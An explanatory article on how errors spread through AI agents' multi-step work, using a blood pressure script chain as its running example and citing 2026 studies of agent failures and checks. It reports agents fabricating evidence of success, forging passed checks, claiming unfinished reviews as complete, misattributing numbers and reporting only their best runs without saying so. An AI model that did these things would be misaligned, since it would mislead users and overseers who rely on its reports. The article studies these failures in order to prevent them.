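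A model can repeat the same false premise across runs. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of silent failures in programming, compared the wrong fixes that a model produced in five attempts at the same task. They were nearly identical, which suggests that the model consistently misread the task rather than failing by chance. Seven tasks produced silent failures in at least three of the four models tested, and sixteen others did so in only one. A researcher who runs the blood pressure study five times and gets 2.05 each time has therefore learned little about whether the join is right, though a different model might give a different result.

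### Evidence that nobody uses

Silent errors often leave some evidence. If join.py prints the size of its output, 1,300 goes into the context, where the 1,000 from clean.py may still be present. A careful reader would stop there, but neither number comes with a warning, so the model has to compare them to detect the mismatch.

Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for evidence of this sort in their 95 failures. In 68 of them (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 32 of those it appeared before the agent made the mistake. The agents failed to act on this evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In 41 runs it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms remarked that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

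The annotators behind those percentages knew that the runs had failed, which makes contradictions easier to find. The study also has no successful runs for comparison. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, and their results support the same conclusion. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). The agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before the point of no recovery. Attention may not explain the whole difference, because some of the signs in successful runs may have been easier to interpret.

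Whether agents catch their mistakes depends heavily on what the environment prints. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven. Programming agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because a failing test or a crash alerted them later. Agents doing general computer work noticed more of their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, because nothing in their environment confirmed whether a fix had worked. In bioinformatics, where the study had just 102 runs, agents tended both to miss their mistakes and to leave them unfixed. The blood pressure study, which had no test for its coefficient, most closely resembles the bioinformatics runs.

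### How a wrong file or belief spreads

Once analysis.csv has 1,300 rows, later scripts can be correct and still give wrong results. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, lists this silent spread of errors to all later stages as one of four key challenges in building data pipelines automatically. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that builds an early database table without filtering out deleted records, so every analysis that reuses the table gives inflated figures.

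*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long data analyses, where errors can carry over into later steps. Its 68 tasks, built from public data-analysis notebooks, average 33 requests each. The agent answered the requests in order, in a session that kept its variables and results, and many requests depended on work from much earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of five models from 2026, with 48% of answers correct. Average accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Later requests were also more complicated, so inherited errors can't explain the whole drop.

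Between 52% and 69% of wrong answers, depending on the model, were classified as failures to remember, maintain or correctly reuse earlier work. In the largest class of these failures, the current step was correct but an earlier result was wrong. The agents also took fewer steps per request as the session went on, 4.3 fewer on average by the late stages. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents checked less and relied more on what they had already built, which made early errors harder to find.

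Xu and colleagues also wiped the session's stored variables once during each task, so that the agent had to rebuild what it needed from the conversation. This helped slightly where an agent had been doing badly but hurt substantially where it had been doing well. That is roughly what we would expect if stored results carry errors forward in some runs and save the agent from redoing useful work in others.

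An agent's false belief can carry over into later steps, just as a faulty file can. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to Alex Turner, sent the question to someone else, and assumed Alex had received it. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Each report was reasonable given its belief that the message had reached Alex.

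Rahman and colleagues measured this clustering by labelling each step of a run. In programming runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These ratios overstate how much one error causes the next, because hard tasks can produce many errors in a row even when none causes another. But the share of errors that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, also fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. In 84% of the failed runs in these two fields, the final step looked correct.

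### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs in their data contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the decisive one in each run. An error therefore doesn't reliably predict that a run will fail, and an agent can repair many errors without finding the decisive one.

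An agent tends to fix a problem where it appears rather than at its source. Suppose report.py draws a chart that requires one row per patient, and it crashes because some patient numbers occur twice. The agent adds a line to report.py that removes the duplicates. The chart now shows 1,000 patients, but the t-value next to it still comes from 1,300 rows. The run's only error message is gone, and analysis.csv still contains the duplicates.

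In the Villanova study, a problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs, and an agent responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information from the run, and only four removed part of it. A new plan typically changed the agent's next action but not the belief that had caused the problem, and the same loop came back in another form.

A long repair attempt is a clue that the agent has misdiagnosed the error. In Zhao and colleagues' data, successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones took twelve. Only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly after the point of no recovery. Most often, in 28% of them, the agent ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 24%, it mainly worked on the wrong cause, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. In another 15%, it kept repeating the same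 approach. Much of a failed run's trace may therefore concern something other than the actual error, even if its many tests and corrections can look like careful work.

### Success claimed after failure

With the faulty join, the agent would honestly report the t-value that regress.py computed, with no reason to doubt it. In other failed runs, the agent claims success and makes up the evidence for it.

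Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, and the median starting point was that step itself. This order suggests that fabrication is mostly a response to failure rather than its cause. The agent has run out of ways to do the task but is still instructed to deliver a finished result. Rahman and colleagues saw agents write placeholder solutions, simulate a completed run or forge a passed check. Some of the runs with such fabrications counted as solved. The behavior was most common in open-ended, science-like tasks, where no automatic test could expose it.

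Newer studies still find misleading reports, although the rates depend heavily on the situation. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested what six models reported after a tool had failed. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses and invented details in 28.3%. The three models tested first falsely claimed success 85% of the time in scenarios that forced them to choose between given answers, and close to 0% of the time in neutrally worded ones. The scenarios also differed in content, so the study can't isolate the effect of wording.

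Many misleading reports present partial work as complete, without inventing any evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Runs with misleading reports were more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted in the files.

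*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims in agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking, so the changes never arrived where the user needed them.

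## How often do the resulting papers misreport the work?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write 135 research papers and compared each paper with the agent's code, files and logs. They found that 114 of the papers (84%) failed this integrity check. All 15 papers from each of six agents failed, compared with four of the 15 from GPT-6 Astra.

An earlier benchmark also found a high failure rate. In MLR-Bench, published in 2025, agents came up with a machine-learning idea, tested it and wrote a paper. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that roughly 80% of the tasks given to coding agents ended with fabricated or invalid results. The models in that test are long out of date. The two studies count different things as failures, so their similar percentages don't mean that nothing has improved since.

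### Fifteen problems set by scientists

Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, supplied the 15 problems for *Into the Unknown*. Each proposed follow-ups to their own papers, choosing work that nobody had published and that would deserve publication if done well. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all need only computation. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs test functions faster than two existing methods.

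The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a written task specification. It had to submit a follow-up paper with its code and logs. It had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, a machine with eight GPUs. When an agent stopped working, the harness could restart it to review and improve its submission, for up to five rounds. Each paper took 14 hours on average.

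A submission had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the work is free of fabrication and of claims that nobody can verify.
- Completeness: the required parts of the paper, code and records are all there.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the scientific standard that the scientist set.

Each condition consists of many specific questions. Claude Opus 5 drafted them from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then edited them. The agents received all the requirements in advance in the specification, including the rule that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. To meet a condition, a paper had to pass every item.

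No paper met all three conditions, and none met the scientists' standard. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. The agents differed far more on integrity.

| Agent | Integrity items passed, average | Papers passing every item (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
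| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

An agent can fall short of the scientist's standard and still report honestly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing method in one test but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset, and it also missed its target for data efficiency. The agent acknowledged this, stopped trying to improve the method and reported both shortfalls in its paper. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs and found that the agent gave up early in this way in 34. In 21, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

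*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the same 135 papers, found that a given agent did not misreport more on the problems that took it longer, even though errors could build up over a longer run. Papers that passed on integrity had a median run time of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed, but this link disappears in a comparison that accounts for the agent and the problem. The failed papers took longer because the slower agents were less reliable.

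### What counts as a failure

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. A paper can appear in several of these counts. Less often, an agent used data during development that it should have kept for the final test (23 papers), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) or misreported the results of the existing method it was trying to beat (15). In only two papers, the agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed.

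Many of the mismatches look minor. Alfaqeeh and colleagues list a paper that reports 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another that reports ten repetitions where the agent ran nine, which barely changes an average. Other mismatches are serious. One paper describes a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied, which can mean that the paper is about a different model from the one that produced its numbers. Both kinds of mismatch count equally as a failed item.

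A badly built check can lead to false claims of completed work. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the script that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second script to confirm that everything had run, which took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. It printed "41/41" even though four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

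The all-items rule is strict because the judge applied about 18 integrity items per paper on average. If the items were independent, a paper with a 90% chance of passing each of 18 items would pass all of them only 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of its items, and 27% of its papers passed outright, somewhat more than the 15%, because its failures clustered in some papers.

Lee and colleagues also report results under a softer rule that requires a paper to pass only 90% of the 18 items, which allows one missed item. This raises the number of passing papers from four to nine for Claude Opus 5.5 and from six to nine for GPT-5.6 Sol, so several of their papers had failed the stricter rule by a single item. The softer rule makes no difference to the six lowest-scoring agents, which missed an average of six to eight items per paper. Most of their papers would fail even if the rule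 allowed two or three missed items.

The integrity verdicts have had little human checking. Scientists who read a sample of the papers agreed with the judge on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its aim, but Lee and colleagues did not ask them about integrity. The pass rate also depends on the judge, since a second AI model passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. The figure of 114 is therefore less certain than the large gap between the table's top and bottom agents.

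### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the evidence may be fabricated, meaning that no run produced it, or misattributed, meaning that a run produced it for a different experiment, metric or condition. To separate the two, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors left 211 reported results. The annotators traced 158 of these to a file that gave the value for the quantity described in the paper. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as values for something else, and six had no source there.

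Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed in the files. After correction for how the sample was drawn, the share is 81%. The sample also overrepresented easily verified numbers, so 53 out of 211 isn't the rate of unsupported numbers in a typical paper. The weighted rate is about 23% in one part of the sample and 31% in the other.

In one paper, the agent reported a fidelity (a measure of how close a quantum state is to the intended one) of 0.9992 for its new method, but the value came from a run of the older method used for comparison. Elsewhere, an agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, or the result of a single repetition as the average of three. The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented, since some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

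The same thing could easily happen in the blood pressure study. Suppose the agent first fits a regression without age and finds that each extra visit goes with a drop of 1.9 points in blood pressure. It then adds age, as the researcher asked, and the drop shrinks to 0.8. If the agent writes "after adjusting for age, each visit lowered blood pressure by 1.9 points", it reports the first regression's result as if it came from the second. The sentence is false and misleads readers as badly as a made-up number would.

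Invented and misattributed numbers have to be caught and prevented in different ways, though. An auditor who suspects that 1.9 was invented can search the folder for it, and a made-up number will ideally be missing. If 1.9 was misattributed, the search will find it in the log of the first regression, so the auditor has to establish which regression the sentence refers to and whether that one produced 1.9. An automatic checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues tries to verify this kind of link. Invented results raise the question of why an agent would deceive, and a developer might respond by changing how the model is trained. Misattribution calls for better bookkeeping, such as results files with descriptive labels and reports in which code inserts the numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting numbers from results files would remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they did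 not test this. Code can still pick the wrong row of a file, although that mistake is much easier to find.

The figure of four in five probably overstates the share of innocent mix-ups, because the folders hold thousands of values and an invented number can match one by accident. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to produce values that were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still occurred somewhere in the files. Numbers invented from scratch might match less often, since the altered ones stay close to real results. In one case that the annotators labelled as misattributed, a paper reported that a method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching entry recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent is unlikely to have copied the multiplier from there. The fidelity of 0.9992 is a more convincing example of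 a mix-up, because the entry it matches measures the same quantity in a closely related run.

The labels also don't show whether the wrong number made the result look better than the right one would have. Careless copying should produce errors in both directions, so it would be a less convincing explanation if most of the misattributed numbers favoured the agent's own method, as the fidelity figure may have.

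### The best of many runs

A paper can mislead even when every number in it is real and correctly labelled, if the agent ran an experiment many times and reported only the best result. Suppose a new training method is no better than the old one, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will typically be about 1.9 points above the average by luck. The equivalent in the blood pressure study is trying many versions of the regression. If visits had no effect and 20 versions gave independent results, the chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Versions that use the same patients are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

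The clearest evidence that agents misreport their work comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a technique for training AI models that matched the gains from a recent human paper they had not seen. The paper's technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye's summary of the results, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human paper's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

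According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the full InnovationEval report by Owen found that the agents behind those claims had trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, although their traces show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after removing the selection that went beyond what the rules allowed. The test so far covers only one target paper, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

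A paper misreports the work if it presents the best result from 20 versions and leaves out the other 19. Running many versions is common and acceptable, and a reader who knows about all 20 can discount the result or ask for a fresh run of the chosen version. Tracing the number back to its run will not expose the omission, because that run did produce the number. Only a record of all the runs shows that the reported result was selected from 20.

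In *Into the Unknown*, the judge marked 5% of the items on selective reporting as failed. But a judge can detect discarded runs only if the agent left some sign of them. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, and the specifications could require a record of attempted work. The true rate of selective reporting may therefore be higher.

### Cases from medicine and drug research

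In applied research, a report can match the logs and still be wrong, because the error happened before the agent started writing the report. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested this with a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. They had the original data and script, so they knew the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, attempted the analysis 18 times across three versions of the Claude app and finished 17 runs. It wrote its own analysis plan first in half of the runs and was given one in the other half.

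When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes in the main comparison instead of 5,978. The agent had used "less than" where the definition required "less than or equal to", or the reverse, which dropped 184 eyes without producing an error message. In two of the three versions of the app, all six runs had the wrong number, so repeating the analysis there would only have confirmed it. When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the published study in a separate session without any files, it gave the correct figure of 5,978.

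A detailed plan fixed the number of eyes in seven of the eight completed runs. The plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the regression and explained why, but all eight runs included it. In the original study, the rate of reaching good vision rose by about 43% for every five additional letters a patient could read at the start. This figure was between 22% and 26% in four of the runs and close to the original in the other four. A reader with only the plan and the report could not have told which four were wrong.

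In one run, the agent switched from the programming language R to Python and split the patients' histories into too many intervals, which produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. As with the 300 extra rows in the blood pressure study, the software accepted the table. The model's apparent accuracy in ranking patients rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Another result in the same run was reversed, so that patients with better vision at the start seemed to keep good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this paradoxical and wrote a confident interpretation of it.

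In nearly all runs, the numbers in the written results agreed with the logs, a much better record than in *Into the Unknown*. The tasks may explain part of the difference. These reports covered three outcomes from one analysis, while the physics and chemistry papers drew on many similar experiments, which offer far more chances to pick the wrong number. In one clear lapse in disclosure, a script crashed, the agent repaired and reran it, and the summary described the new results without mentioning the rerun, so the saved script was not the one that produced the reported numbers. Wu and colleagues rated eight of the 17 longer narrative summaries as fully satisfactory and seven as having minor problems. Two had clinically meaningful errors: the reversed result, and a claim that one drug was better than another on an outcome where the original study had found no difference.

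*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a small error while investigating whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts, then carried on. The danger is that a wrong answer about one molecule becomes the basis for the next decision, such as which compound to study further. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

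### Newer models and lesser failures

Agents are improving quickly, which is the best argument against a bleak reading of these numbers. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity items in *Into the Unknown*, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 90.4%. The judge found numbers that contradicted the evidence in 14 of Opus 5's 15 papers, in five of Opus 5.5's and in none of GPT-6 Astra's, which also had no mismatches between paper and code. The overall failure rate of 84% pools nine agents, and the best agent's rate of 27% is more relevant to someone choosing an agent today.

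GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. However, the second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, also found the fewest integrity failures in the papers by OpenAI's two agents. The improvement in Opus 5.5 is harder to interpret. The judge examined only two or three items about numbers per paper, mostly concerning the main results. The automatic checker, which looks at all the numbers, could confirm just 14% of those in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5's main results may therefore be more reliable than the rest of its numbers. The agents also ran in different harnesses, so the differences between them may not be due to the models alone.

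Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, passed none of its 15 integrity checks in *Into the Unknown* but looked more honest in another study, and a different harness may help explain why. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The main system ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness with general guidelines and built-in steps for checking progress. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Nature Portfolio article in Chinese, the agent caught its own fabrications and did not game its task. The reviewers still rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them one and two out of six, because it had made little progress on the questions. Two papers are too few to establish that better supervision prevents misreporting, and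 the reviewers did not apply the integrity items of *Into the Unknown*.

Some of the failures in *Into the Unknown* are also documentation problems. An agent that didn't save a log of each repetition, or a plan dated before the experiments, may still have done exactly what its paper describes. Such missing files count against completeness, where nearly every submission failed, and it would be unfair to call those papers dishonest. The integrity failures are harder to excuse, because in most of them the paper contradicts files that do exist. But some of these could be fixed by correcting one sentence, such as by changing "ten repetitions" to "nine".

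Nobody has graded human papers by the same rules, so it isn't clear how much worse the agents are than people. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology, in which roughly half of the papers had at least one that did not match the other statistics reported with it. That check used only the numbers printed in the papers. The agents also had to submit their code and logs, and comparing the human papers with the same material would presumably have turned up more errors.

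## What can stop an error before the next script uses it?

The faulty join in the blood pressure study is easiest to catch just after join.py finishes, when the only wrong file is analysis.csv, which has 1,300 rows for 1,000 patients. Once regress.py has read that file, the estimates are wrong too, and the report soon will be.

An imperfect check between two scripts can still help. The Villanova study of failed multi-agent runs, by Wang and colleagues, illustrates this with a small model. In the model, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of permanently ruining the run. If nothing removes errors, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If checks give the agent a 25% chance per step of removing an error, about 60% are. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the gain is general. With checks, an error lasts three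 or four steps on average instead of 20, so it has less time to do damage.

### Assertions and known answers

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the script if the condition is false. An assertion at the end of join.py could require analysis.csv to have as many rows as patients_clean.csv. With 1,300 rows in analysis.csv and 1,000 in patients_clean.csv, the script would crash, and agents usually fix crashes. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents used deliberately faulty tools. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a believable wrong number.

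In the earlier calculation, an agent that fixed every crash but missed every silent error got a clean result in 82% of 100-step runs. If assertions turned half of its silent errors into crashes, that share would rise to 90%.

Counting rows would miss a join that duplicates 300 patients and loses 300 others. A second assertion, that each patient number occurs only once, would catch it. A third could check that the visits in analysis.csv add up to the number of rows in visits.csv for these patients. In the faulty file the sum is too high because it counts the visits of 300 patients twice.

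Range and unit checks catch other kinds of errors. If one clinic recorded blood pressure in kilopascals, a reading of 120 mmHg would appear as 16, and a rule that rejects values below 50 would stop the script. The same rule would accept all 1,300 rows of the faulty join, since every value in them is real. A range check would also miss a reversed sign in a change in blood pressure, because a rise of ten points is as plausible as a fall of ten.

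An agent can also satisfy an assertion without fixing the problem. To get back to 1,000 rows, it might keep only the first row for each patient. That happens to work here because both rows carry the same total. But if join.py had counted visits separately for each clinic, a patient with three visits to one clinic and two to another could be left with three visits instead of five. The row count check would pass, and only the comparison of totals would fail.

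A known-answer test runs a script on a small input for which someone has already worked out the right output. For join.py, three invented patients are enough if one of them went to two clinics. The correct output has three rows and the faulty script produces four. The faulty script still passes if the person who wrote the test didn't think to include a patient who went to two clinics.

The test also has to check the output that the error affects. Suppose the researcher simulates 1,000 patients for whom each visit lowers blood pressure by two points, and runs them through the faulty chain. The estimated effect will be close to two points, because duplicating 300 typical patients barely changes it. But the duplicates make the standard error too small. The researcher could detect this by simulating 1,000 datasets in which visits have no effect and counting how many results are significant at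 the 5% level. A correct chain would give about 50 and the faulty one about 100.

Each of these checks covers only the version of the file it examined. If the agent edits clean.py and reruns the chain, a pass on the old analysis.csv is no evidence about the new one, so the harness has to repeat the check whenever the file or anything upstream of it changes.

### Contracts, beliefs and sources

A task contract sets out the required outcome, the limits of the task and the evidence that will count as success. It is fixed before the run starts, so the agent may change its plan later but not these criteria. A contract for the blood pressure study might specify 1,000 patients, one row for each, and a regression that adjusts for age and starting blood pressure. Comparing the file with that contract would expose the join. This check is needed because agents can break written rules. In the Moorfields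 eye study, all eight runs with a detailed plan included a variable despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out. A contract also can't cover a problem that the researcher didn't foresee.

The agent can also check its beliefs against the files before acting on them. Its note that each patient appears only once was true of patients_clean.csv but is false for analysis.csv. A one-line count before the regression would print 1,300 rows and 1,000 different patient numbers. This check only works for facts the files contain. If a patient has no recorded visits in March, the agent can't tell from the files whether the patient stayed at home or the clinic failed to send its records.

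A harness can also block a fact from being stored in the agent's notes unless it comes with a source, such as the output of a command. Wang and colleagues judged this the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 failures they studied, more than any other remedy, mostly because it would have blocked fabricated facts. It wouldn't necessarily stop the join, because the note about unique patients has a genuine source, the output of clean.py, and so meets the requirement. The source entry would have to name the file and its version, so that a fact about patients_clean.csv isn't mistaken for a fact about analysis.csv. The entry would also have to stay intact through compaction, since a summary can change "not checked" to "verified".

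A stall rule interrupts a run after a set number of repeated attempts or a period without progress. It could have shortened the 81 turns that one agent spent waiting for a reply from Alex Turner. It would not catch the faulty join, because that run never stalls.

Finally, a person or another model that took no part in the work can inspect the files and the evidence that the agent ignored. Such a judge would catch the join error if it compared the two row counts, though AI judges also overlook things.

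Wang and colleagues estimated how many of their 95 failures each kind of check would have reached.

| Check | What it compares | Would it catch the faulty join? | Failures reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | the work with evidence the agent did not use | if it compares the row counts | 74% |
| Task contract | the work with fixed requirements | if the contract requires one row per patient | 67% |
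| Re-checking beliefs | the agent's beliefs with the current files | if it happens after the join | 43% |
| Stall rule | progress with a limit | no | 40% |
| Required sources | stored facts with their origin | only if the source names the file | 38% |
| Tests, including assertions | a file or result with the expected one | with a row count or a two-clinic patient | 21% |

These percentages are Claude's judgments from reading the traces of failed runs. For each run, Claude marked every check that could have observed the fault and acted on it, often several. Nobody reran the agents with the checks in place, so the percentages don't measure how many failures the checks would have prevented. A judge would have had access to the decisive evidence in 74% of the failures, but it might have ignored that evidence, as the agents did.

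The figure for tests is probably low because most of the tasks were questions with no file or program to test. In a chain of scripts, almost every step leaves a file whose rows can be counted, so tests should be able to catch far more of the errors. Wang and colleagues themselves prefer tests to AI judges for any requirement that a test can cover.

The percentages can't be added together either, because different checks may miss the same errors. If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. But if the second misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, 16% get past both. Checks that read the same input tend towards the higher figure. So after a model has reviewed the agent's summary, an assertion on the actual file is likely to catch more of the remaining errors than a second model reading the same summary.

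### Returning to a checkpoint

When a check fails, the harness can return the run to a checkpoint from before the error. It has to restore the files and the model's context together. Otherwise, either the faulty analysis.csv stays in the folder or conclusions drawn from it stay in the context.

Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures in the Villanova study. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to state that the agent shared with others. If the plan for the blood pressure study is to count visits "by patient and clinic", an agent restored to the moment before it wrote join.py will probably write the same join again. It may write a different script by chance, but the wrong fixes in *Confident and Wrong*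 were nearly identical from one attempt to the next.

A checkpoint doesn't detect errors either, so a person or a program has to notice the error first and work out how far back to go. In the runs where the decisive error came 20 steps before its first symptom, restoring the latest checkpoint would have brought the error back too.

Some newer systems restore more selectively. Wang and colleagues describe AgentRewind, which resumes from a checkpoint with information about the previous attempt, so the agent has a reason to do something different. REVISE recomputes only the work that a correction invalidates. After a repair to join.py, it would rerun regress.py and report.py but not download.py or clean.py. This requires a record of which files depend on which.

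### A million steps by majority

Repeating a step and comparing the answers is a check that needs no known answer. Meyerson and colleagues used it to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

Every move was a separate task for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. It returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer led every other by k votes, then passed the winning position to the next call.

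Suppose a single answer is correct with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. The correct answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

If a model picks the right move 99% of the time and the winning move must lead by three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, so a run of a million moves succeeds only 34% of the time. A lead of four raises this to 99% and takes about four calls per move. Without voting, the chance of success is practically zero. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99, so a lead of seven would be enough for a trillion moves. The model Meyerson and colleagues used erred less than 1% of the time, so they could use a lead of three, and their run finished without a wrong move.

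The steps have to be tiny because votes count only if they match. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and it could take tens of thousands of calls to get even two correct answers.

Voting also requires the errors to differ between attempts. The model had far more difficulty with a few moves than with the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system therefore discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, instead of trying to repair them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

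The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the strategy was in the prompt, every step had one correct answer, and all answers had the same form. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a known plan from having the insight to make one, and leave the second mostly to future work. In the blood pressure study, five attempts at join.py would give five different scripts. A harness could instead compare outputs such as row counts, but that helps only if the model usually gets the join right. If 40% of attempts produce the correct table and the rest make the same mistake, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong table more likely to win. The correct table wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten.

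Script chains also need voting less for routine execution, because a script such as join.py treats every row the same way, without random slips. The errors come from decisions about what the script should do, and these are the hardest to settle by vote. Voting is more promising when the model itself does repetitive work, such as reading 10,000 doctors' notes to record which patients smoke.

### Auditing each change

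*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate audit after each subtask, which doesn't require several identical answers. It divides the run between a manager, an executor and an auditor. The manager keeps a list of requirements, files and facts, and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It has no access to the files and can only assign one subtask at a time, with criteria for accepting the result. The executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context, and the auditor then inspects the result with read-only tools.

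The auditor receives the executor's short report but not its reasoning or trace, and has to find its own evidence in the files. The manager can mark an item as completed only if the audit supports it. If the auditor changes any of the work it is inspecting, the harness records a violation and the manager can't use that audit to mark the item as completed.

After running join.py, the executor might report that it has added the visit counts. The auditor would open analysis.csv, find two rows for some patients and mark the subtask as incomplete, so regress.py would never receive the file. But this depends on the manager's criteria requiring one row per patient. If they only required a column of visit counts, the faulty table could pass.

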